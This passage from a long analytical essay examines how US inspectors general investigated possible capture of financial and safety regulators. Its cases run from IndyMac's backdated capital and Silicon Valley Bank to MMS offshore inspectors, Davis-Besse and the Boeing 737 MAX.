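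Barasch had billed Stanford for 12 hours of work, according to the SEC (2012). He agreed to pay a $50,000 civil fine to the Justice Department. In a settlement with the SEC, he accepted a one-year ban on practising before the agency, without admitting or denying its allegations.

Barasch's later conduct doesn't show that he spared Stanford in the hope of being hired. Kotz's evidence fits the "stats" explanation better, because the office tended to neglect any case unlikely to produce a quick result, whoever the target was. Barasch's contact with the outside lawyer for Stanford's firm is harder to dismiss. The lawyer had once run the SEC's Fort Worth office, and Kotz thought he might have assured Barasch in 1998 that "there was nothing there". If so, Barasch may have trusted a former colleague over his own examiners. That would be a clear example of influence through familiarity, but the evidence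 doesn't establish that it happened.

Kotz referred Barasch to the bar authorities in Texas and the District of Columbia. He also asked the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, to consider action against individual employees and to clarify procedures in seven areas. Schapiro replied in *Statement From Chairman Schapiro on OIG Report 526* (2010) that the events dated from 1997 to 2005 and that much had changed since. Her reply was fair, but new leaders can bring back the same incentives if they keep measuring performance by the number of cases. IGs have the same problem because they are often judged by arrests and indictments.

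### How a material loss review works

Kotz could choose whether to investigate Madoff and Stanford, but the law requires IGs to review costly failures of insured banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays insured depositors from the Deposit Insurance Fund. If the FDIC estimates that a failure will cost the fund more than $50 million, the IG of the agency that supervised the bank must carry out a material loss review.

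The IG has to establish why the bank's problems caused the loss, review the agency's supervision and make any appropriate recommendations. The IG's staff read the examination reports and working papers, compare them with the agency's manuals, and interview examiners and their managers. When IndyMac failed in 2008, the IG had to finish the review within six months of the loss becoming apparent, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB*.

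An automatic review is valuable where capture is a risk, because a regulator cannot talk its IG out of doing one and a timid IG cannot choose to skip it. But only a loss triggers the review, so a regulator can be lenient with a bank for years without one as long as the bank survives. The IG also starts out knowing that the bank failed, which makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were at the time.

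Early reviews of the financial crisis produced similar findings about different regulators. The Treasury's IG said in a semiannual report to the U.S. Congress that the supervisors of IndyMac and three other failed banks had examined them on time and spotted their problems, but had been slow to take enforcement action. Capture could explain the delay, but caution, optimism or fear of causing the failures they wanted to prevent could explain it just as well.

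### IndyMac's backdated capital

IndyMac was a large mortgage lender and a thrift, a type of savings bank. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), then part of the Treasury, closed it on 11 July 2008, at an estimated cost of $10.7 billion to the deposit insurance fund. In its material loss review, the Treasury IG faulted the OTS for weak enforcement. ProPublica's *IndyMac Exposes Rift Between Regulators* described a behind-the-scenes fight between the OTS and the FDIC.

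A more serious finding came from a note of a telephone call, which the SEC found while reviewing the files of IndyMac's outside auditor, Ernst & Young. The FDIC's IG passed the note to the Treasury's IG, who opened a separate inquiry at Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson's request.

The call on 9 May 2008 was between IndyMac's chief executive, an Ernst & Young partner and the OTS's western regional director. HousingWire's *IndyMac Probe Uncovers Backdated Cash Infusion* named the director as Darrel Dochow. The auditor wanted corrections that would have pushed IndyMac's capital ratio for 31 March below 10 per cent, the minimum for a "well-capitalized" bank. Below that level, IndyMac would have needed the FDIC's permission to accept brokered deposits, which middlemen collect from savers and place with banks.

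IndyMac's parent company put $50 million into the bank on the day of the call. The chief executive asked whether the bank could record new capital as if it had arrived by 31 March, and the director agreed. They backdated $18 million, the amount IndyMac needed to stay above 10 per cent. The bank failed two months later.

The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) shows how auditors tested the excuses given for backdating. An OTS deputy director said he had been told that IndyMac's parent company had promised the capital contribution in writing before the quarter ended, which might have justified the backdated entry. At the IG's prompting, his staff looked for the written promise and found that it did not exist. The IG's staff then checked the parent company's bank statements and found that the company had about $18.3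 million on 31 March, so it could have made the contribution then but did not.

The IG also asked the OTS for similar cases. The OTS checked 241 amended financial reports from one year and found five more thrifts that had backdated capital:

- At one, the OTS's senior deputy director had ordered the backdating himself, although a regional official recalled a warning on the call that the thrift lacked the documents to justify it.
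- At another, the OTS told the thrift not to backdate the money, then did nothing when it went ahead.
- At two more, the OTS found out later and let the entries stand, in one case because the deadline for corrections had passed.
- It made only the fifth reverse the entry.

IndyMac is the case here that comes closest to capture. Bagley's three questions are unusually easy to answer for this one decision. The bank asked for a favour, the regulator granted it the same day without seeing any documents, and the auditor would not have accepted the figures without that approval. The IG called the involvement of such senior officials "alarming".

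Nobody established why OTS officials did this. At the thrift where the OTS gave the order, the idea came from the regulator, which suggests that officials were trying to keep weak thrifts looking healthy, perhaps to avoid a panic or protect the OTS's record. The OTS also depended on fees from thrifts, so it had a reason to want them to survive. This makes bribery or personal favours a less likely explanation than officials having come to identify with the thrifts they regulated.

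Both officials went on administrative leave, and the regional director later retired. The OTS issued guidance forbidding backdating and planned computer checks for suspicious changes in capital. It declined to write specific instructions for examiners who discover backdating, and the IG accepted that decision.

### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual, another thrift under the OTS, is the largest bank to have failed in US history. Its failure did not trigger a material loss review, because JPMorgan Chase bought the bank in September 2008 and the deposit fund lost nothing. The IGs of the Treasury and the FDIC examined the failure anyway. In their *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank*, they set out, among other things, to find why the bank failed and to assess the OTS as its supervisor and the FDIC as its insurer.

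The two inspectors general, Thorson and Rymer, concluded that WaMu failed mainly because its managers pursued risky lending with lax standards, and that the OTS had not done enough to curb it (Rooney, 2010, *WaMu's risky lending led to failure, regulators say*). They presented their work to the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in April 2010 (Thorson, 2010, *Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson*; Rymer, 2010).

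The subcommittee's own report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, addresses motive more directly, blaming an OTS "culture of deference to bank management" and describing demoralised examiners whose supervisors did not back them. In 2008, as losses mounted, the OTS took only two enforcement actions, both informal and secret, with few binding measures or deadlines. The report also said that conflicts of interest "may have" made the OTS less willing to be tough. Washington Mutual was the largest thrift the OTS oversaw and supplied as much as 15 per cent of the agency's income.

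Managers' refusal to act on problems their examiners find is among the better signs of capture, and here the OTS also had a financial motive. It is still hard to tell whether the managers were influenced by the fees or sincerely believed that a profitable bank was a sound one. The subcommittee thought the OTS let short-term profits excuse high risk, which can happen without a corrupt motive. The remedy is similar in either case, which is to keep a regulator from depending on one company's fees and to protect examiners who disagree with their managers.

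The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS and gave most of its work to other bank regulators. It also created the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight, because an IG could normally examine only regulators within his or her own agency. The failures of Washington Mutual and IndyMac had involved both the Treasury's OTS and the separate FDIC. The Treasury's IG chairs the council, and its members include the IGs of the Fed, the FDIC, the SEC and the housing finance agency, whose acting IG was forced out in 2025.

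The council lets IGs share concerns and suggest improvements across the financial system. Its members can vote to form a working group, but only to examine the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the committee of regulators that watches for risks to the whole system. If the council suspected that a regulator had been captured, that regulator's own IG would still have to investigate.

### Silicon Valley Bank

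The Fed's IG had to review Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) after the bank failed in March 2023. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion. SVB served technology start-ups and their investors, and its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. About 94 per cent of its deposits were above the insurance limit. On 8 March it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day.

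The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) under authority delegated by the Fed's Board of Governors. For its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), staff of the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General read the San Francisco Fed's examination records and interviewed 25 officials and employees of the San Francisco Fed and the Board. The review found that supervision did not keep pace with SVB's growth, that the handover to a team for larger banks went badly, and that examiners paid too little attention to rising interest rates.

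The hours that examiners spent on SVB illustrate the first problem. A computer model that the Fed had designed for small local banks recommended how much examination work SVB needed.

| Year | SVB's assets | Hours the model recommended | Hours examiners spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Almost $70 billion | 4,870 | 7,919 |
| 2020 | Over $100 billion | 3,920 | 6,872 |
| 2022, under the large-bank team | Over $200 billion | Not given | 24,719 |

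In both 2019 and 2020, the model allotted only 50 hours to liquidity, the bank's ability to meet withdrawals. The bank later failed because it ran short of liquidity. Some staff thought they could override the model, while others thought they had to follow it. One staff member called its recommendations "a detrimental handcuff".

The Fed rates banks from 1, the best, to 5. Examiners gave SVB a 1 for liquidity in three successive full examinations, even after one of them had criticised how it managed liquidity risk. In February 2023 Fed staff showed the governors that SVB's unrealised losses had reached 110 per cent of its capital. When the bank failed a month later, its liquidity rating was still 2, or satisfactory, and a review of its interest-rate risk was scheduled for May.

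The team for regional banks trusted SVB's good financial results and gave too little weight to its poor risk management. The large-bank team then concentrated on risk management and missed how quickly the bank's finances were getting worse. These opposite mistakes look more like the result of poor organisation than of a consistent bias towards the bank.

Politics also affected how the Fed supervised SVB. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which banks automatically faced stricter standards, and a Fed official told the IG that the Board took this as a message to reduce the burden of supervision. Staff were then reluctant to prepare SVB for the stricter standards because they didn't want to seem to be imposing them early. One interviewee described a constant "tug of war" with the industry.

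SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked the Senate in 2015 to raise the threshold for those standards. If there was capture in this case, much of it probably happened in Congress, which is outside the IG's jurisdiction.

Becker also sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised his bank. Under federal law, member banks elect six of each Reserve Bank's nine directors, and Fed policy keeps directors out of supervisory matters and away from confidential information about banks. The IG's staff heard of no case in which Becker had influenced supervision, but they thought his seat created the appearance of a conflict. Officials had considered removing him when they planned to lower SVB's ratings, but they kept him because the market might have taken his departure as a sign that the bank was in trouble.

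That decision shows how an arrangement meant to be harmless can restrict a regulator even if nobody abuses it. But the review is weak evidence for or against actual influence because, as the IG noted, it "does not serve any investigatory purposes". The IG's staff asked about conflicts in interviews but did not search for influence as Kotz had.

The Fed accepted all seven recommendations and promised to complete most of the work by the end of 2024. The Federal Reserve (2023) had already published its own review in April, after less than seven weeks' work. A senior Fed official wrote that the IG's findings "reinforce the results of" that review, according to beSpacific. This agreement is reassuring, but it also suggests that the IG told the Fed little that it did not already know.

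### What the Fed's IG has examined since

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, commissioned another report on SVB's failure. In September 2026 she said its early results supported her call for new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). She returned to the subject the next month (Bowman, 2026, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on supervisory modernization*). A leader who wants to change supervision has good reason to study a failure, but when she commissions the study, she also chooses who does it and what they ask. An IG's review is a useful check because she doesn't choose the reviewers or their questions.

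Two IG reports from 2026 dealt with routine work at the Fed. In July, the IG found that staff had taken "several months" to update their records after banks fixed problems that examiners had raised (Campbell, 2026, *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings*). The delay hurt banks by leaving old criticisms on their files, which is a small piece of evidence against the idea that the Fed's errors always favour the industry.

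The other report, in September, examined the kind of risk that Becker's seat had exposed. Campbell (2026), in *Fed to address conflicts of interest for reserve bank officials*, reported that the IG found Reserve Banks were inconsistent in how they searched for new directors and checked their shareholdings, and that the Fed said it would address the conflicts. An IG can do this sort of work before a bank fails and without accusing any director of wrongdoing.

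### What insiders saw at the New York Fed

The clearest accounts of deference to banks came from outside the IG system. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to examine why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and found them too deferential to the banks and afraid to speak up. One employee told him that capture had set in within weeks of their starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people who would challenge banks and their own bosses. Few people outside the New York Fed knew of his report until the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, released it in 2011.

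Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed that October to examine Goldman Sachs from an office inside the bank. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She said it fired her for refusing to withdraw her finding that Goldman had no proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014 before trial.

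ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings in September 2014. In one, a senior supervisor described a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". His team questioned Goldman about the deal, but a colleague later worried that pressing too hard might discourage Goldman from telling them about such deals.

Together with Beim's interviews, the recordings are better evidence of a deferential culture than anything in the IG reports, because they captured how supervisors talked among themselves before anyone had to explain a failure. They don't prove that Goldman got a decision it should not have had, since the deal was legal and Segarra chose what to record.

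No IG exposed this, partly because the Fed's IG has no general authority over the twelve Reserve Banks, which are separate corporations whose staff are not federal employees. But the Board delegates supervision to the Reserve Banks, and the IG can review how they carry it out, as it did in its SVB review of the San Francisco Fed. In October 2014, a few weeks after the broadcast, the IG also criticised the New York Fed for missing chances to examine the JPMorgan office that lost about $6 billion in the "London Whale" trades of 2012.

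So the IG could have looked at how New York's examiners dealt with Goldman, but it didn't have to. No material loss review was due because no large New York bank had failed at the deposit fund's expense, partly because the government had rescued those banks. A review of files might not have detected the problem anyway, because staff who expect their managers to back down put few objections in writing. Beim and Segarra had evidence from outside the files. Beim had the support of the New York Fed's president and spoke privately with people who trusted him, and Segarra recorded conversations.

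In 2016 the IG addressed the subject more directly by reporting on whether staff who supervised the largest banks felt able to voice their opinions. It found that their willingness to do so varied between Reserve Banks and between teams. An IG at any regulator could repeat such a survey every few years, without waiting for a bank to fail or an employee to make secret recordings.

### How often they found improper influence

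| Inquiry | Improper influence on the regulator | Main failing | Before the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff | None found | Inexperience and narrow examinations | No |
| Stanford | None found, though a former official later worked for Stanford | Preference for quick cases | No |
| IndyMac and five other thrifts | Senior officials approved or ordered false reporting, one of them at a bank's request | Leniency towards weak thrifts | No |
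| Washington Mutual | None proved, though Senate investigators suspected conflicts of interest | Failure to curb risky lending | No |
| Silicon Valley Bank | None reported, but an apparent conflict | Slow, badly organised supervision | No |

In all five cases, the IG began investigating after the losses and found incompetence, caution or misplaced leniency. In one, the IG also exposed an improper favour to a bank. These cases are famous failures, not a random sample, so they cannot show how common capture is among financial regulators.

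The "none found" entries also deserve different weight. Kotz looked hard for improper relationships, using millions of emails and sworn testimony, so the fact that he found none is evidence that they did not cause the Madoff and Stanford failures. The SVB review's entry carries less weight because the review was not designed to find such relationships. None of the five inquiries could have ruled out the quieter deference that Beim described, because an official can defer to a bank out of admiration, without any improper relationship.

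In at least one case, an IG could have inquired earlier. By 2003 the Fort Worth files held three examination reports that pointed to the same fraud, and a series of enforcement decisions not to act on it. An IG who sampled dropped referrals that year and asked the examiners whether they agreed with the outcome could have found the Stanford fraud before it reached $1.5 billion.

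## What inspectors general found in safety regulators

Safety regulators have no equivalent of the material loss review that follows a costly bank failure. IGs investigated them because an informant called, a campaign group complained or a Cabinet secretary asked. Evidence of leniency is also harder to find, because most lenient safety decisions do no visible harm. An aeroplane with an overdue inspection will probably land safely, so an IG often has to judge a decision without an accident as evidence.

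### Offshore oil: gifts and friendships

Until 2010 one bureau of the Interior Department, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and inspected the platforms for safety. It took some of that share as oil and gas instead of cash. About 50 employees near Denver ran this "royalty-in-kind" programme and sold the oil back to the industry.

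The Interior Department OIG's *Minerals Management Service Royalty-in-Kind Oil Sales Process* (May 2008) reviewed 718 packages of oil that companies won by bidding between 2001 and 2006. MMS later changed the terms of 121 packages, and only three of the changes favoured the government. The IG valued the others at about $4.4 million. The imbalance alone doesn't prove favouritism, because companies seldom ask for changes that cost them money. But the staff had no clear criteria for agreeing to a change, and they used contract terms that came from the industry.

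That September, the IG, Earl Devaney, told the Interior Secretary in *OIG Investigations of MMS Employees* that nearly a third of the programme's staff had socialised with oil and gas companies and taken gifts from them. Two employees had accepted gifts on at least 135 occasions, and some staff had slept with industry contacts. Staff thought of themselves as running a business and had explored a formal exemption from federal ethics rules.

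Devaney's office spent more than two years and nearly $5.3 million on the investigations, interviewed 233 people and reviewed about 470,000 pages. Chevron refused to cooperate. The Justice Department declined to prosecute two former senior officials, but another former employee pleaded guilty in a related contracting case. The investigations cost more money than the contract changes were worth.

The gifts made headlines, but Devaney told a House committee that four earlier reports, including the one on oil sales, were "the most substantive in content" (*Testimony of Earl E. Devaney*, 2008). Those reports covered how MMS had handled public money, while the gifts only suggested why it had acted as it did. He also stressed that most of the programme's employees had taken no part in the misconduct.

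None of this concerned safety. Two further cases did, and the acting IG, Kendall (2010), in *Island Operating Company, et. al*, published them together.

One was about Donald Howard, a regional supervisor in New Orleans. Between 2004 and 2006 he accepted hunting trips, a fishing trip and other gifts worth about $6,678 from Rowan, a drilling contractor. After a hurricane sank one of Rowan's rigs, he improperly sent the company a letter directing it to salvage the wreck, apparently because Rowan had asked him to. The letter seemed important to Rowan's attempt to collect $90 million in insurance. Of all the offshore cases, this comes closest to a favour in return for gifts, yet prosecutors charged Howard only with leaving gifts off a disclosure form. He received a year's probation and a $3,000 fine.

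The other case began with an anonymous letter about safety inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Investigators interviewed 15 inspectors and supervisors and read hundreds of emails. They found that gifts from oil companies were common until MMS dismissed Howard in January 2007, and became much rarer afterward. Two inspectors had flown to a college football game on a private plane with a manager from an offshore company. One of them emailed an oil company employee that he took "gifts" only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway".

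If he meant it, the friendship would have made him lenient even without gifts, and a ban on gifts does not end such friendships. The district manager said that almost all his inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that some had known people in the industry since childhood.

Investigators also found that an inspector had discussed a job with Island Operating Company, a platform contractor, while inspecting platforms where it worked. He had recorded 16 violations in 47 inspections before the talks began, and recorded none in four inspections afterwards. Even if he had stayed as strict as before, he would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of finding none in four visits, given his earlier rate of about one violation in every three inspections. The IG could prove that he should have withdrawn from those inspections, but not that he went easy on the company.

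In the Lake Charles case, a confidential source alleged that company staff had filled in inspection forms in pencil for inspectors to write over in ink. The inspector general checked 556 files and could not tell whether anyone had committed fraud. Federal prosecutors declined to prosecute.

### Deepwater Horizon and the end of MMS

The IG's office sent MMS the Lake Charles report on 12 April 2010 and gave it 90 days to reply. Eight days later the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the country's worst offshore oil spill. Kendall released the report early, on 25 May. The same day she posted the Howard report, which her office had finished in February 2009. Neither case involved the rig, so neither explains the explosion, but the public could not read the IG's accounts of the safety staff until after the disaster.

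By then the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, had ordered MMS to be split up. His order of 19 May separated safety enforcement from revenue collection. *Senate Hearing 111-1035*, from the Senate Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Subcommittee, examined the order. By October 2011 three bodies had replaced MMS, one each for revenue, leasing and safety.

The division removed a plausible cause of leniency, because an agency that earns billions from drilling has a reason not to interrupt it. The IG's recommendations in September 2008 had been much narrower. They covered discipline, gifts, conduct and supervision within the royalty programme, but not whether one agency should both sell drilling rights and police drilling.

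Salazar also asked the IG's office to find out what was wrong with MMS's safety work. The Interior Department OIG's *A New Horizon* (2010) drew on more than 140 interviews, two staff surveys and over 2,000 documents. In the New Orleans district, applications to modify wells rose from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009, and the district was receiving ten more a week than it could process. Engineers who took companies' calls at night had been told not to use the databases that held each well's history. Of 3,370 drilling permits in the Gulf region since 2005, a fifth included at least one departure from the normal requirements.

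The evaluators found no evidence that overwork had led to an improper approval. But they thought tired engineers, under pressure from companies for quick answers, were more likely to make mistakes. As with Bagley's pipeline agency, a staff shortage could produce much the same leniency as capture.

The IG's part in this work raises Laguarda's question about independence. Salazar had set up a board to recommend safety reforms, and the IG was among the senior officials who led its review, according to Marine Link's *OCS Safety Board Report Next Steps on Reforms* (2010). Kendall then published her own report based on largely the same evidence. Wald's *Report Finds Oil Drilling Inspectors in Disarray* (2010) recorded that Michael Bromwich, who was running the reformed agency, complained of "serious deficiencies and errors" and said the report ignored recent changes. He had a point about the recent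 changes, since the team had finished its fieldwork in July and the report came out in December. Kendall herself acknowledged that some findings might be out of date.

### Davis-Besse: the weight of an operator's costs

On 30 December 2002, Hubert Bell, the inspector general of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reported on why the NRC had let a reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio keep running after its own staff had drafted an order to shut it down. The report followed a complaint from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. *Davis-Besse* (Arora, 2013) reproduces it.

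A steel lid about six inches thick covers the reactor vessel, and 69 tubes called nozzles pass through it. In early 2001 another plant found cracks running around some of its nozzles. If such a crack went all the way round, the nozzle could shoot out and the reactor could lose its cooling water. In August the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

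Ten of the 12 plants complied and another got 19 extra days. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown on 30 March 2002. All six plants of similar design had already found cracks. The decision then turned within two weeks:

- On 16 November the NRC's director of reactor regulation forwarded the draft order, with a memo stating that adequate protection of the public "cannot be assured" without the inspections. The agency's lawyers had no objection.
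- On about 27 November a senior manager told FirstEnergy's president about the order and asked what the company could do to make it unnecessary.
- On 28 November FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler and take other precautions.
- On 29 November the director accepted the offer, and the NRC never issued the order.

Before the NRC accepted the offer, 12 to 16 of its staff met and voted twice. In the first vote, three people favored issuing the order instead of accepting the offer. The manager in charge then asked whether anyone expected a nozzle to shoot out, or another serious safety event, before 16 February, and nobody did.

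The second question was much easier for the company to satisfy. The draft order required FirstEnergy to show that the plant was safe, while the second vote was in effect about whether the staff expected an accident. Bell concluded that the NRC appeared to have informally set an "unreasonably high burden" by requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting down a plant.

His most contested finding was that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The company had told senior officials what an extra shutdown would cost. The director told investigators that he could properly consider costs as long as safety came first, because one of the NRC's official goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on companies.

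The commissioners replied within ten days. According to *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, a memo from their chairman, Meserve (2003), they accepted part of one finding and unanimously called the other four "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". Meserve pointed out that the August notice had allowed companies to justify a later date, that the staff had agreed there was no significant safety concern, and that the IG had not challenged the staff's technical assessment. When the plant shut down, the nozzle cracks were within the range the staff had predicted.

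George Mulley, an official in Bell's office, stood by the report but told ENR, a construction and engineering magazine, that the report did not say the staff had given costs too much weight or sacrificed safety. This narrows the finding a great deal, because if the NRC was entitled to consider costs and did not give them too much weight, the IG had described a policy rather than a failing.

Bell's evidence about procedure was much stronger. The staff had no minutes of the meeting and no list of who attended. They had told the commissioners' assistants that the decision did not explicitly meet four of the agency's five safety principles, and they did not write down their reasons for it until a year later. Meserve accepted the criticism about records. A memo written at the time might also have settled the argument about motive.

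The February inspection also found a hole about five inches long that nobody at the NRC had been looking for. Acid from the cooling water had eaten through the lid's main steel, leaving only a lining three-eighths of an inch thick to hold in the reactor's pressure. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called it the most serious safety issue at a commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Meserve thought it unfair to judge the November decision by a danger the staff had not known about.

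But whatever weight the staff gave to costs, they had relied on FirstEnergy for their information about the lid. Bell had left the accuracy of that information to other investigators. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to win the delay.

The NRC was much more receptive to a second inquiry by Bell, which concerned its failure to act on signs of leaking acid during a shutdown in 2000. In *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, Collins (2004) told Bell that the staff agreed they should improve their programmes. Bell (2004) wrote in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that their reply conceded an "institutional failure". Officials may find it easier to admit that they missed something than that they were lenient with a company.

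### Southwest Airlines: a broken rule

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it had missed compulsory checks for cracks in the bodies of 46 Boeing 737s. The planes had made almost 60,000 flights while the checks were overdue. They should have stopped flying until someone inspected them, but the FAA supervisor for Southwest's maintenance let them keep flying, and they made another 1,451 flights in just over a week. He also accepted the airline's report as a "voluntary disclosure", which normally spares an airline any penalty if it has stopped the violation, even though Southwest had not stopped it.

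FAA inspectors who objected took their evidence to Congress. Calvin Scovel, the Transportation Department's IG, told a House committee in April 2008 that the FAA office had developed an "overly collaborative" relationship with Southwest. His evidence was unusually strong because the inspection order set a deadline, flight records showed who had missed it, and the disclosure showed when the FAA knew. The FAA proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million and settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

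### The 737 MAX: when the company checks itself

The FAA lets manufacturers do much of the work of certifying their own aircraft. It has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and the people who designed a part usually understand it best. Delegation also saves companies from waiting for the FAA. It works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer submits plans that explain which safety rules apply to each system and how it will show that the system meets them.
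2. The FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to delegate.
3. Authorised employees of the manufacturer review the delegated work on the FAA's behalf, while the manufacturer pays their salaries.
4. The FAA supervises those employees and decides whether to certify the aircraft.

At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. These employees face a conflict of interest because their managers want the aircraft approved on time. The FAA is also supposed to keep the riskiest work for itself, but it learns what is risky largely from the manufacturer.

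Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. A fault in one sensor could trigger it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after MCAS repeatedly forced their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people.

Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao then asked the department's IG for what the IG's office described as an "objective and detailed factual history" of the certification. The resulting report, published in 2020, found that Boeing had first presented MCAS as a small change to an existing system and said MCAS would rarely operate. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail much further. The FAA's flight-test staff knew, but Boeing did not submit certification documents detailing the change to the agency.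 The FAA's main certification engineers, and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed, told the IG they had not known about it.

Some people in the FAA had the information, but it did not reach the colleagues who needed it, so Boeing was not the only obstacle.

In a second report, in February 2021, the IG examined why the process had allowed this. Centre for Aviation's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021) reports that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established procedure, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. AVweb reported that the guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an existing aircraft model. This gap suited Boeing, which was updating a 1960s design, but the IG did not show that Boeing had shaped the guidance for that purpose.

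The IG also doubted that the FAA's oversight of Boeing's delegated employees could reliably identify the next serious risk. Shepardson (2021) reported in *U.S. audit report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of Boeing 737 MAX* that the FAA accepted all 14 recommendations and said it had already made substantial progress. Two months earlier, Congress had passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gives the FAA more say over which of their employees may act on its behalf.

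Delegation survived because the FAA would have to hire hundreds of engineers, many of them from Boeing, to do all the work itself. The better argument is about which work to delegate. A company's employees can reasonably check a familiar part against a clear standard, but they are badly placed to decide whether their employer's new system is risky enough for the regulator to examine.

After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the IG shifted his attention from Boeing's designs to its factories. In October 2024 he reported that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving production problems at Boeing were not effective, and he made 16 more recommendations. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and it returned part of that authority to Boeing in September 2025.

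### Medicines: three approvals out of 24

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can give "accelerated approval" to a drug for a serious illness before the company has shown that the drug helps patients. The company must show that the drug has an effect, such as a change on a brain scan, that is likely to predict a benefit. It must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. Patients get promising drugs sooner, but some of the drugs turn out not to work.

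In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, although its outside advisers had voted against the drug. Two months later the Health and Human Services inspector general announced a review, citing, among other things, allegations of an "inappropriately close relationship" between the FDA and industry, according to RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*.

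The HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (January 2025) found that the FDA's approach was consistent for 21 of the 24 drugs the IG reviewed closely. The other three were aducanumab, eteplirsen (for Duchenne muscular dystrophy), and Makena (to prevent premature birth). The FDA approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers or its advisers. Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program* reported that in two cases the FDA relied on analyses the company had not originally planned, and that it had no records of some meetings with companies.

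Unplanned analyses matter because a company that searches its data after a disappointing trial can often find a group of patients who, by chance, seem to have improved. Aducanumab and Makena have since left the market, and the trial to confirm eteplirsen's benefit is late, according to Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025).

Three out of 24 is not a reliable estimate of how often the FDA gets such decisions wrong, because aducanumab prompted the review and so was not chosen at random. A failed drug also does not prove a bad decision, because accelerated approval is meant to accept some failures in return for speed. Patients and their families had also campaigned hard for eteplirsen, so pressure on the FDA did not come only from the drug's manufacturer.

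BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) reported that the review found neither malfeasance nor a systemic problem. But an IG cannot learn much about a close relationship from meetings that nobody recorded. The missing records are a failing in themselves, and they make the lack of any finding of favouritism less reassuring.

### What each inspector general could prove

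Improper gifts were the easiest violations to prove. Federal employees may not accept gifts worth more than $20 at a time, or $50 a year, from a company they deal with, so an IG needs only a date, a price and a name. Southwest's overdue inspections were almost as easy to prove. In both cases the IG could show that someone had broken a rule without working out what the regulator would otherwise have done.

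The other cases were harder because the rules permitted most of what the officials did. The NRC had a goal of sparing companies unnecessary costs, Congress had authorised the FAA to delegate, and the law let the FDA approve drugs on incomplete evidence. Officials could take any of these too far without breaking a rule. An IG could then criticise the agency's reasoning, guidance or records, but had little chance of proving that officials had deferred to companies.

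The easiest findings to prove were not always the most important. The MMS investigators documented football tickets and shotguns that inspectors had won as door prizes, but could not show that any platform was less safe as a result. The 737 MAX audit found that the FAA and Boeing had followed a process that failed to prevent 346 deaths.

The agencies' responses followed a similar pattern:

| Case | What the IG criticised or recommended | What the agency did |
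|---|---|---|
| MMS royalty programme, 2008 | No clear rules for changing contracts; a ban on gifts, a code of conduct and closer supervision | Replaced the manager and tightened checks on contract changes; Salazar announced the programme's end in 2009 |
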